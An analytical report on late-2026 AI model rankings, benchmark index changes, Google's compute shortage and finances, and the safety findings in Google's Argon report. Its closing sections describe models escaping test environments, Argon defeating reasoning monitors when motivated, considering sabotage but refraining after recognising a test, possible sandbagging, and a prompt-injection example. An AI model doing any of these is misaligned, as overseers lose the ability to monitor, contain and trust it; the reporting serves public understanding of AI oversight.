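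The release of Fable 5.2 also meant that Kantrowitz's claim was no longer true, at least in general. Anthropic's latest public model was now clearly ahead of Argon, three weeks after the interview and four weeks after Argon went on sale.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the index, according to the list of recent launches on the page of *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 and came third, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Artificial Analysis described its gain over Carbon as small. Going into December, Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Neon third, with Carbon just behind.

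Individual tests gave other results. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67.2 per cent. Carbon had 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1, and Fable 5.2 was not in the top three, according to Artificial Analysis. Each model makes 198 attempts, and only six successes separated the top three, which had 133, 129 and 127. Argon had 113, or 57.1 per cent.

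### Why Argon's score fell from 53 to 50

On version 5.0 of the index, Argon was seven points behind Astra, which puts Argon at about 50. Both had scored 53 a month earlier, before Artificial Analysis replaced much of the test. The models themselves had not changed.

| Model | Version 4.3, September | Version 5.0, October |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
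| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 |

The three models that had tied at 53 were now spread over eight points. Artificial Analysis had dropped four tests that made up 35 per cent of the old index: tasks from 44 occupations, scientific programming, reasoning over long texts and Humanity's Last Exam. It had also halved the weight of the questions about long documents and switched to a harder selection of physics problems.

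Three tests with a combined weight of 40 per cent replaced them. The first is a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the second is FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real open-source software and gets no credit if it fails any essential check. The third is Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra had beaten Argon by 10.4 points. It counts for 15 per cent of the new index, so it alone put Argon about 1.6 points further behind Astra.

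Argon's score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that it got worse, and its 53 in September can't be compared with Carbon's 59 in October. For example, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, on version 4.1, and 47 in September, on version 4.3. Someone who ignored the version numbers would wrongly conclude that Carbon had only caught up with a model from July.

In November, Artificial Analysis regraded the physics problems and called the result version 5.0.1. That is probably why Opus 5.5, which had scored 58, then appeared with 59 in Google's comparison with Neon, as reported in Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Neon's 61 should be compared with that 59, not with Carbon's original score.

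Costs have the same problem. Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task on version 4.3 and $12.99 on version 5.0 because the new mix of tasks takes more work.

The Vals Index seems to have changed as well. Opus 5.5 scored 66.97 per cent when Argon came out and 70.1 per cent in the comparison with Neon five weeks later, without any announced change to the model. Neon's score of 70.9 per cent, which ranked second, therefore can't be compared directly with Argon's 68.9 per cent from October. Argon had nevertheless lost first place by 18 November.

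### What Google recommended Argon for

Google still had a role for Argon when it released Carbon. Carbon was for the hardest work, such as complex multi-step programming, open-ended scientific research and long jobs that need a lot of checking. Google said in International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* that Argon would probably remain "the ideal choice for the majority of software engineering and knowledge work".

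That advice was out of date eight days later, when Neon replaced Argon in Google's range. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* dates the replacement to 18 November, 36 days after Argon went on general sale. A Google post that Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) recorded on 3 December names only Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

Prices also gave developers little reason to stay with Argon. Carbon had the same launch price as Argon, so from 10 November they could use the stronger model for the same amount per token. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a quarter less than the standard price of Argon or Carbon.

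The newer models also did better than Argon on many of the tests Google had used to advertise it. Scores in the table are percentages, except for Vending-Bench 2.

| Test | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Newer Google model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 51.3 | 41.4 | 56.3 (Neon) |
| RiemannBench | 76.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 (Neon) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.9 | 63.3 | 70.5 (Neon) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $13,718 | $15,515 | $16,843 (Neon) |
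| GraphWalks, longest texts | 84.2 | 71.8 | 96.2 (Carbon) |
| ExploitGym | 42.0 | 42.4 | 54.8 (Carbon) |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4 | 85.4 | 88.2 (Carbon) |

Argon had trailed Astra on four of these seven tests, but its successors passed Astra on all of them. By then, OpenAI had replaced Astra too. Google said Neon ranked first overall on AutomationBench, even after the releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, Google kept its lead in office procedures, the best-supported part of Kantrowitz's claim, but with a different model.

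### What a lead of three weeks is worth

The lead is usually worth little to a buyer. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month on Astra and reads on 20 October that Argon is better. If Argon would complete two more tasks in every 100, and each failure costs the company $20 in staff time, switching would save $4,000 a month. But the company would also have to test Argon on its own work, rewrite its instructions and repeat its security checks, at a one-off cost of, say, $10,000.

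If the company stays with Argon, it recovers that money in two and a half months. If it wants the top-ranked model at all times, it will move again on 10 November, having saved about $2,800, and pay for another switch. It makes sense for the company to ask how much better a model is than the one it already uses and whether the difference will cover the cost of moving, which a first-place ranking doesn't show.

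Even a short lead may be worth using when switching is easy. A developer who already uses Argon through Google's tools can move to Carbon mostly by changing the model's name in a program and rerunning the usual tests. Switching is also easier for companies that buy several makers' models through one service.

Buyers who can wait a little often get nearly the same quality for much less money. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5, then the leader, and cost $1.04 per task compared with Fable 5's $2.75. Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5's lead had shrunk from four points to one since 9 June, and that the top three models came from three different companies.

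A short lead matters more to Google than to its customers. At the beginning of September, its best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tenth on the Intelligence Index. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, publicly mocked it with "gemini who?", as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. Eight weeks later, Google had the top score. That must have helped its efforts to keep its engineers and sign large customers, since both depend on where people expect a company to be in a year.

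Google's steady supply of models near the top is better evidence of its recovery than Argon's brief lead on some tests in October. Opus 5.5 led the index for about five weeks and Carbon for less than two, so no company could count on keeping the lead for long. After a summer in which it failed to deliver Gemini 3.5 Pro at all, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, and two of them were among the best in the world when they came out.

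## The compute shortage and who gets the chips

In October 2026, Google was short of the chips it needs to run its models. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google was "capacity constrained" in serving Argon. On the third-quarter earnings call a week later, he said developers' use of Argon in its first week had grown three and a half times faster than their use of Gemini 3, despite the limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

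Demand for Google's models as a whole was also rising. According to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, developers were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by the October results, about 45 per cent more than in July.

Pichai attributed the shortage to old forecasts. Mint quoted him as saying, "The compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024." According to 龙, he added that the surge in agentic work had not yet happened even a year before the interview. Other companies had made the same mistake, and Big Technology quoted him as saying that "everyone wishes you had two times what you had planned for". If a customer asked for capacity in 2027, he said, it would be "incredibly difficult to do".

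A competent planner could easily misjudge demand by a factor of two, because even a modest error in the yearly growth rate compounds. Suppose that in autumn 2024 a company expected demand to double every year, so it ordered enough chips to quadruple its capacity by autumn 2026. If demand instead grew 2.8-fold a year, the company would need eight times its 2024 capacity and have only half of that. If demand grew only 1.4-fold a year, half its capacity would stand idle.

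### Why new capacity takes years

Pichai said it takes two to three years to go from deciding on a data centre to running it, 龙 reported. More money does little to shorten this, because some steps can't start until others finish and many suppliers are short of capacity themselves.

The company first needs land, permission to build and a lot of electricity. A big AI data centre can draw several hundred megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city, so the grid operator may have to build new lines and substations before connecting it. Companies can wait years for a connection, and residents near a proposed site often oppose it.

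Construction takes a year or more. Companies building at the same time all need transformers, cooling equipment and skilled electricians. Pichai named electricians as a possible bottleneck, along with power and memory.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which its researchers use and its cloud customers rent. Outside manufacturers make them, and Google has to book factory time long before it needs the chips. It also buys chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, but Nvidia relies on some of the same factories.

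Each of these chips needs very fast memory beside it to hold the model and the text it is working on. Agentic tasks need a lot of this memory because the record of earlier steps keeps growing. Three companies make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. Without enough memory, Google can't use even the processors it has already paid for.

Chips are usable only when the other parts of a site, such as its power supply, are also in place. A site with 100,000 chips but power for only 70,000 has 30,000 idle chips, and its owner is still short of compute. According to 龙, Pichai spoke of more than 2,000 inputs, any one of which could delay the rest and leave a temporary surplus of some parts. So reports of unused chips in warehouses wouldn't prove that the shortage is over.

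Renting from other companies is quicker. Pichai said in Mint's report that Google had leased some short-term capacity in the previous year to meet customers' needs. But renting is expensive, and it mostly moves existing capacity from one company to another. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reported that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in October to expect the use of third-party capacity to put pressure on profit margins. Her warning is better evidence of a shortage than Pichai's remarks, because a company with spare chips would have no reason to pay for someone else's.

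### Frontier research or paying customers

Google has to divide its chips among its researchers, its cloud customers and its own products. Some people think the researchers get too many, a view 龙 found widespread in investment banks' reports and among corporate technology chiefs. They argued that each new generation of frontier model brings smaller gains and that light models such as Gemini Flash are good enough for most businesses. In their view, Google could put light models into its products, rent out its TPUs at a high price and become the next Nvidia.

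GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Argon for much less money, which gives this argument some support. Light models also need less computing for each answer, so Google could serve more people with the same chips.

Pichai called the compute needed to stay at the frontier "ground zero", and Google's other businesses have to plan around it. Mint reported that they still draw up long-term plans from their own forecasts and existing contracts. But he accepted that customers lose out: "Our cloud business is at any given moment in time forgoing short-term revenues."

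One of Pichai's reasons for staying at the frontier is that Google sees new abilities early, which helps it plan products. If Google learned in spring that its unreleased model could do a day's bookkeeping unaided, it could redesign its office software by autumn. Seeing abilities early has been much less useful for planning data centres, because they take two to three years to build and Google gets only a few months' notice. Google was building frontier models in 2024 and still didn't foresee how much compute agents would need in 2026. By Pichai's account, its competitors didn't either.

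Pichai also said some cloud customers want the best model available. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that, according to Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, customers who build agents with Gemini also buy computing power for the agents' tasks, storage for their memories and databases for the facts they need. More than 2,600 customers had used at least 100 billion tokens each in the past year. If a better model attracts such customers, Google recovers part of its research spending through cloud revenue. However, Kurian's figures cover Gemini models in general and don't separate customers who came for Argon from those who use only Flash.

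The most consequential reason is that the best models will be better at developing their successors. If so, a company that stopped building frontier models for two years to rent out its chips might never catch up, because its rivals would be using better tools to improve their models. The strength of this reason depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is still disputed.

These are good reasons to give research a large share of the chips, but they don't settle how large that share should be. The last few thousand chips given to research may add little to the next model, yet they could earn a lot if rented to customers. Pichai said that some scarcity was good for researchers: "That's what inspires creativity." He gave algorithms that use less memory as an example. Such work can bring large gains, since learning to train a model with a fifth less compute would let the same chips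 do 25 per cent more training. But his remark also slightly strengthens the case for renting out chips, because if researchers do well with somewhat fewer than they want, Google could rent out a few more without much harm to its models.

Google already does part of what its critics recommend. It used to offer TPUs only in its own cloud, but it now also sells complete TPU systems, with networking and software, for customers to install in their own data centres. Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers and mentioned agreements with Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure company, to offer the systems more widely. When a buyer provides the building and power, Google avoids two of its bottlenecks. But the sale still uses scarce chips and memory that Google's researchers and cloud customers could otherwise have used.

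### Alphabet's cloud figures

When Pichai gave the interview, Alphabet's latest results were for the second quarter. Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion, 82 per cent more than a year earlier, and a backlog of about $514 billion, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. At the second quarter's rate of revenue, Google would need a little over five years to work through this backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts.

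Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October. The table compares them with the two earlier quarters, beginning with the figures Pichai gave in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. The first-quarter free cash flow is calculated from the nine-month totals.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
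|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | over $20bn | $24.8bn | $30.7bn |
| Growth on a year earlier | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Google Cloud backlog | over $460bn | $514bn | $561bn |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $35.7bn | $44.9bn | $51.4bn |
| Alphabet's free cash flow | about $10bn | −$5.9bn | −$9.1bn |

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, even as it gave up chips to researchers. Sales of TPU systems contributed to the growth, but Kurian said growth was very strong without them. Critics of the priority given to research can therefore argue only that the cloud business would otherwise have grown even faster. That may well be true, since Google was turning work away.

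The backlog also helps explain Pichai's remark about 2027. Cai and Sriram reported that Ashkenazi expected Google to turn more than 55 per cent of the $561 billion into revenue within 24 months. That is at least $309 billion, or an average of $38.6 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter was a fifth less than that average, so Google has to expand considerably just to deliver what it has already sold.

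### How much revenue Google gives up

Outlook India pointed out that Pichai did not say how much revenue Google forgoes. To estimate it, an outsider would need at least the number of chips that frontier research uses, the share of them that customers would rent, and the hourly price per chip. Multiplying these together and by the number of hours in the period gives the rent Google could have charged.

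If research uses 500,000 chips and customers would rent 90 per cent of them at $2 an hour each, Google would forgo about $2 billion over a quarter of roughly 2,190 hours, or 6 per cent of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue. With two million chips at $3 an hour, it would forgo $11.8 billion, nearly 40 per cent. Both sets of inputs are invented but plausible, and the gap between the results shows how little anyone can conclude without the real figures.

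Alphabet's accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue Google forgoes by using chips for its own AI research. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet had a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which it attributed mainly to AI research and development. Google Cloud had costs of about 64 cents for each dollar of revenue. If the whole loss had been the cost of chips that customers would have rented at that same ratio of costs to revenue, Google would have forgone about $12 billion in revenue in the quarter.

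The true amount is probably well below that, because research budgets also cover salaries and many other expenses. It could be higher only if Alphabet records much of its research computing elsewhere, or if customers desperate for capacity would pay far more than the usual price.

The cost of DeepMind's research also depends on what Google would do instead. Closing DeepMind would free all its chips, but a somewhat smaller research programme is more realistic and would free only some of them. The cost also depends on what happens to the customers Google can't serve, since it would lose the revenue if they signed with Amazon but only receive it later if they waited until 2028. And if better Gemini models bring in cloud customers, Google should deduct what those customers pay from the cost of research.

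### Is the industry building too much?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta will together spend well over $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and networks, according to projections that Cai and Sriram cite. Kantrowitz asked Pichai whether the industry was overbuilding.

Pichai answered that this was not like optical fibre. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Much of it stayed "dark", carrying no signal, and several companies went bankrupt. In 龙's account, Pichai said that Google runs into the limits of its capacity every day. He accepted that there might be temporary local surpluses, but he was certain that the compute Google was planning would eventually be used. In February, he had compared AI infrastructure to America's railways and highways, which became foundations of long-term growth, according to The Siasat Daily's *Sundar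 Pichai backs AI spending, calls it economic foundation*.

Pichai also agreed it was reasonable to say that cloud capacity was sold out until 2028. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had attributed that claim to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on a podcast, and Kantrowitz asked Pichai about it. The claim is weak evidence on its own, because Amazon and Google both sell cloud capacity and benefit if customers think they must sign early. But Google's payments for other companies' capacity suggest that the shortage is real, even if they don't confirm the 2028 date.

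Sceptics can accept that and still think the industry is building too much. A data centre that Google approves today will open in late 2028 or 2029, so its success depends on demand then, and existing contracts provide much less assurance about that period than about the next two years. If Google delivers 55 per cent of its backlog by October 2028, about $252 billion will remain. Spread over the following three years, for example, that would be $84 billion a year, compared with about $154 billion a year until then. Google will sign more contracts in the meantime, but no one knows how many.

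"Sold out" also means that customers have reserved the capacity, though they may not use all of it. A company that fears a shortage may reserve more than it needs or sign with two suppliers. If the shortage eases, it will reserve less next time, and demand will appear to fall even if people use AI as much as before.

Heavy use also does not show that the spending will pay for itself, because that depends on the price customers pay. During the launch discount, customers may have given Argon some work that was not worth the full price to them.

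Pichai's comparison with fibre is also weak because chips lose their value much sooner. Fibre lasts for decades, so much of the unused cable was still good when people began to watch films online. An AI chip loses most of its value within several years, as newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The buildings and power lines last longer, but surplus chips would be worth little if customers took ten years to appear. The railway precedent isn't reassuring for shareholders either, since many of the companies that built railways failed even though the railways were very useful.

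Marek Pokorný, an analyst at the investment firm Portu, called the backlog and the token counts impressive in iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*, but said they pointed to future returns, not ones Alphabet had already earned. He considered the cloud business's growth legitimate but incomplete proof that the investment was paying off, because much of the cost had not yet appeared in the accounts.

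This happens because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, as depreciation. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 114 per cent higher than a year earlier, while its depreciation was only 49 per cent higher, at $8.4 billion. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If that equipment lasts six years on average, it will add $8.3 billion a quarter in depreciation once it is all in use, about as much as the company's total charge now. Some of that depreciation is already in the third-quarter figure, and Search and research will bear part of the rest, but Google Cloud's profit of $11.1 billion still looks less comfortable once the remainder is considered.

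Free cash flow is a better guide to the strain because it counts the spending straight away. It has been negative for two quarters, after never being negative in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company until this summer. The third-quarter figure overstates the strain because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, which has grown as it prepares TPU systems for sale. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been only about $0.6 billion below zero.

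Alphabet's spending is still rising. Rijo calculated that the company has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast for the year. Ashkenazi expects capital spending to "increase significantly" again in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reported that analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027.

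Alphabet covered the gap in the third quarter by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. It could have used its own money instead, as it held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Subtracting debts and leases left $123.2 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)*. If Alphabet overbuilds, it would therefore be in far less danger of failing than the fibre companies were, though its shareholders could still lose a great deal of money.

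Alphabet couldn't stop quickly, however. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that it has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things over the coming years, and has signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have yet to begin. It has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those buildings fail to pay, Alphabet has to. Tenants are most likely to default when demand for compute is weak, which is also when Alphabet would have most trouble filling its own data centres.

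Sceptics can also point to the filing, which shows that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, in which Google owns a minority stake. Part of Crux's demand may therefore depend on Google's money. The contract is only 3 per cent of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, so it doesn't discredit the rest. It would be more worrying if much of the rest came from AI companies that pay with investors' money, but Alphabet's totals don't show how much does.

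A glut is less likely in the next year or so, while the shortages of chips and power that CNA reported keep companies from building as fast as they would like. But shortages encourage suppliers to expand. Memory makers have often responded to high prices by building factories that opened together just as demand weakened, and prices then collapsed. If that happened again around 2028, the companies that had bought when prices were highest would be competing with newcomers who had paid much less.

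The evidence so far supports Pichai's account of the shortage, but not his confidence about the longer term. If he is wrong about the longer term and chips sit idle, Google's researchers could use some of them. Google would lose almost no revenue by giving them the chips, since nobody else would want to rent them, but it would still have to pay for the chips out of its advertising profits.

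## Self-improvement and safety: Pichai's statements and Google's reports

Pichai gave researchers so many chips partly because he thinks the best models will be better at building their successors. Kantrowitz asked whether it was wise to hurry towards that, pointing out that OpenAI's bots had broken out of containment and Google's had accessed a site they shouldn't have.

On self-improvement, Pichai said that Google was "pretty far from the end state". Agents work in loops alongside human researchers on parts of model development, and he expected them to do more of this in 2027.

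On safety, he said that alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, still had "clear gaps". Google therefore monitors models as they work, so that it can step in if one does something unexpected, and isolates them from other systems. Customers can also decide which data a model may access.

When Kantrowitz in effect asked whether all this was enough, Pichai said it was "reasonable to be worried". He thought the industry next needed common standards and independent evaluators, much as companies have accounting standards and outside auditors. He also expected that regulation would eventually play a role.

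### How far off the end state is

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as the point when AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. By that definition, Pichai was right about Google. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main figures from Google DeepMind's October report on Argon. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person's input, and a person reviewed every change before release. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had failed.

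"Pretty far" describes how much is left to automate and gives no timescale. Agents handled 7.5 per cent of code changes entirely by themselves in April and 11.9 per cent in September. The share will reach half in the spring of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Two measurements are too few to show which is more likely, and code is only part of the work.

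Big Technology presented Pichai's remark as disagreement with people who expect AI to improve itself without human help very soon. Those people include some of his own employees. The research firm Gladstone AI surveyed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and most respondents thought recursive self-improvement could begin within three to twelve months, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*. Pichai gave no date, so he may disagree with them less than the headline suggests.

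### How Google measured the speed-up

Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who works on Gemini, sounded more excited than Pichai. In a round-table discussion about Argon that Google released in mid-October, he said the company was starting to get on the treadmill of recursive self-improvement. According to Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), he added that researchers and the model now work side by side on the next version. As evidence, he pointed to the Flash models Google released before Argon.

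Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same week, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process of producing a better model, from the first idea to the finished product. Suppose that process takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent writing code. If agents cut those 30 days to ten, the whole process would still take 80 days, and it would take 70 even if they wrote the code instantly.

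Google has a real example of this effect. Its agent AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, but total training time fell by only about 1 per cent, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. These figures imply that the calculation took up roughly a twentieth of the training time.

DeepMind looked for an end-to-end effect in two main ways. It asked 12 senior managers and specialists about the effect, though they could only estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. It also built an index of Gemini's progress from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. This 30 per cent increase in the rate was not statistically significant.

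This result doesn't rule out a speed-up. If DeepMind used the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the standard error of the difference must have been at least 0.014 points a month. The data would then be compatible both with no acceleration and with progress nearly 60 per cent faster than before. A few months of releases aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. That is plausible, since Alphabet's capital spending had more than doubled in a year, but the causes are hard to separate. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Argon's agents found ways to save memory across Google's data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes, roughly the memory of a few hundred large servers. If researchers use capacity that agents have freed, their gains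 come from both computing power and AI.

### Whether Google contradicted itself

Brin and the safety report can both be right, because he was describing how Google works and DeepMind was measuring how fast it progresses. If each generation of models took twice as much engineering as the last, and agents doubled what the engineers got done, Google would need the agents just to keep up its old pace. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Brin had called self-improvement a "critical contributor" to Argon, and even that could be true if Google's progress had not sped up.

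The report is harder to reconcile with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that he said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he called it a major factor in both the quality of the four Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Six weeks before the interview, DeepMind had attributed the unusually high score of Argon, one of the four, to investment and compute.

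Fuller accounts of the interview reduce the conflict. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with only part of Gemini's improvement and gave no figure for its effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). In Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that much of the improvement came from investments and bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden change. Agents handled fewer than one in ten code changes alone that spring.

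Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon also came out after the October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have seen gains that DeepMind couldn't yet measure. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. But it would be surprising if self-improvement had gone from no clear effect to a major one in six weeks.

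Google had different motives in the safety report and the interview. In a safety report, strong acceleration would be a danger requiring stricter controls, and DeepMind rated the risk as low for now. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu spoke a month after Alphabet's spending had alarmed investors, and he had good reason to make its research sound powerful. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, though they are too imprecise to prove him wrong.

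Anthropic may be further along. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The estimate is a reason not to treat Google's result as typical of the industry, though it doesn't show that Google's pace has doubled too.

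### What "tested it safely" could mean

Pichai also told Kantrowitz that Google had "tested it safely and deployed it carefully". He may have meant that Google checked Argon for dangers, or that the testing itself did no harm.

The September incidents bear on the second meaning. Reports that month described Gemini models leaving a test environment, and Kantrowitz was referring to this when he mentioned a site they shouldn't have accessed. Laboratories test models in isolation to keep mistakes from having effects outside, so any such departure is a failure of containment, even if it does no damage. Neither man said Argon was involved. Pichai didn't discuss the incident in his answer, though he named isolation as an area where Google was investing.

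Other companies had similar trouble. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's models had left their test environment and reached platforms on the open internet. Days before Google announced Argon, Pichai and the heads of other AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising stronger internal controls and monitoring.

The claim that Google deployed Argon carefully has better support. Google kept the model from the general public for two weeks, saying it first had to strengthen its protections against misuse and hidden malicious instructions, its monitoring for misbehaviour, and its isolation of test environments. It also gave the US government early access. Two weeks is a short time for so much work, although Google had presumably begun well before the announcement.

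### The safety report

Google has become much more open about safety since April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. It released Argon with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report.

The report begins with Google's safeguards, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. It then covers misuse, with chapters on weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The next part is about loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. It includes the assessment of AI research and a study of Argon's alignment.

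Google sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and tests whether a model is near them. It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of them, according to the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could give significant help to people planning high-impact attacks.
- **Biological weapons:** it could supply information that helps someone cause severe harm.
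- **Stealth and situational awareness:** it could undermine or evade human oversight.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than a finding that Argon has these abilities. But a model too weak to help with an attack is safe even when its safeguards fail, and Argon may not be that weak. Its safety therefore depends on its safeguards, and Google has to show that they work. The version given to the Fairwind specialists has no guardrails on cyber work, so Google relies mostly on having chosen the right people.

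The third threshold matters for Pichai's argument that monitoring makes up for gaps in alignment. Google says one of its most effective techniques is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It avoids using the results to train the model, because the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning instead of behaving better. Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat this monitoring if it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. The monitoring is therefore useful, but least dependable when a model is hiding something.

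Outside testers also examined Argon. Each of the three misuse chapters in Google's report has a section on independent testing, but these sections are only about a page long, so readers learn much less about these tests than about Google's own. The assessment of whether AI is speeding up research has no section on independent testing.

### Hidden instructions

Argon did well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The agent should treat that instruction as part of the email, not as an order.

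Google reported that Argon resisted such attacks in most test scenarios and did significantly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the tests. Mowshowitz called its resistance "world class". This is an advantage for a model that Google sells for long office jobs, since an agent that processes thousands of documents will process some it can't trust.

Resisting "most" attacks still leaves a risk, because attackers can try again. If a model resists 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Customers therefore also need the control Pichai mentioned over what data a model can reach, because an agent can't forward bank statements it has no access to.

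### A model that recognises tests

Argon's safety results are harder to trust because it recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and a model may behave better when it believes researchers are watching. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon considers an act of sabotage and decides against it because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason might not apply when Argon is doing ordinary office work.

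Suppose two models both misbehave in 10 per cent of tempting situations, but never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 20 per cent of tests, so researchers see it misbehave in 8 per cent of them. The newer one recognises 80 per cent, so they see it misbehave in only 2 per cent. The newer model looks four times as safe, although both would misbehave equally often with customers. Some of Argon's apparent improvement over earlier models could likewise come from recognising more tests.

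Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because a model that recognises such a test might deliberately do badly and appear less capable than it is. Google's chapter on weapons has a section on this possibility. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much recognising tests had affected the results, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

Benchmark scores are open to similar doubts. A model that recognises a coding test might work harder than usual, or focus on passing the automatic checks and neglect everything else. Its score would then overstate how well it does for customers. This could explain why some Google employees complained that Argon did better on benchmarks than in real work, but no published result shows that recognition was the cause. Even if it was, that wouldn't tell us how Argon compares with its rivals unless they recognise tests less often.

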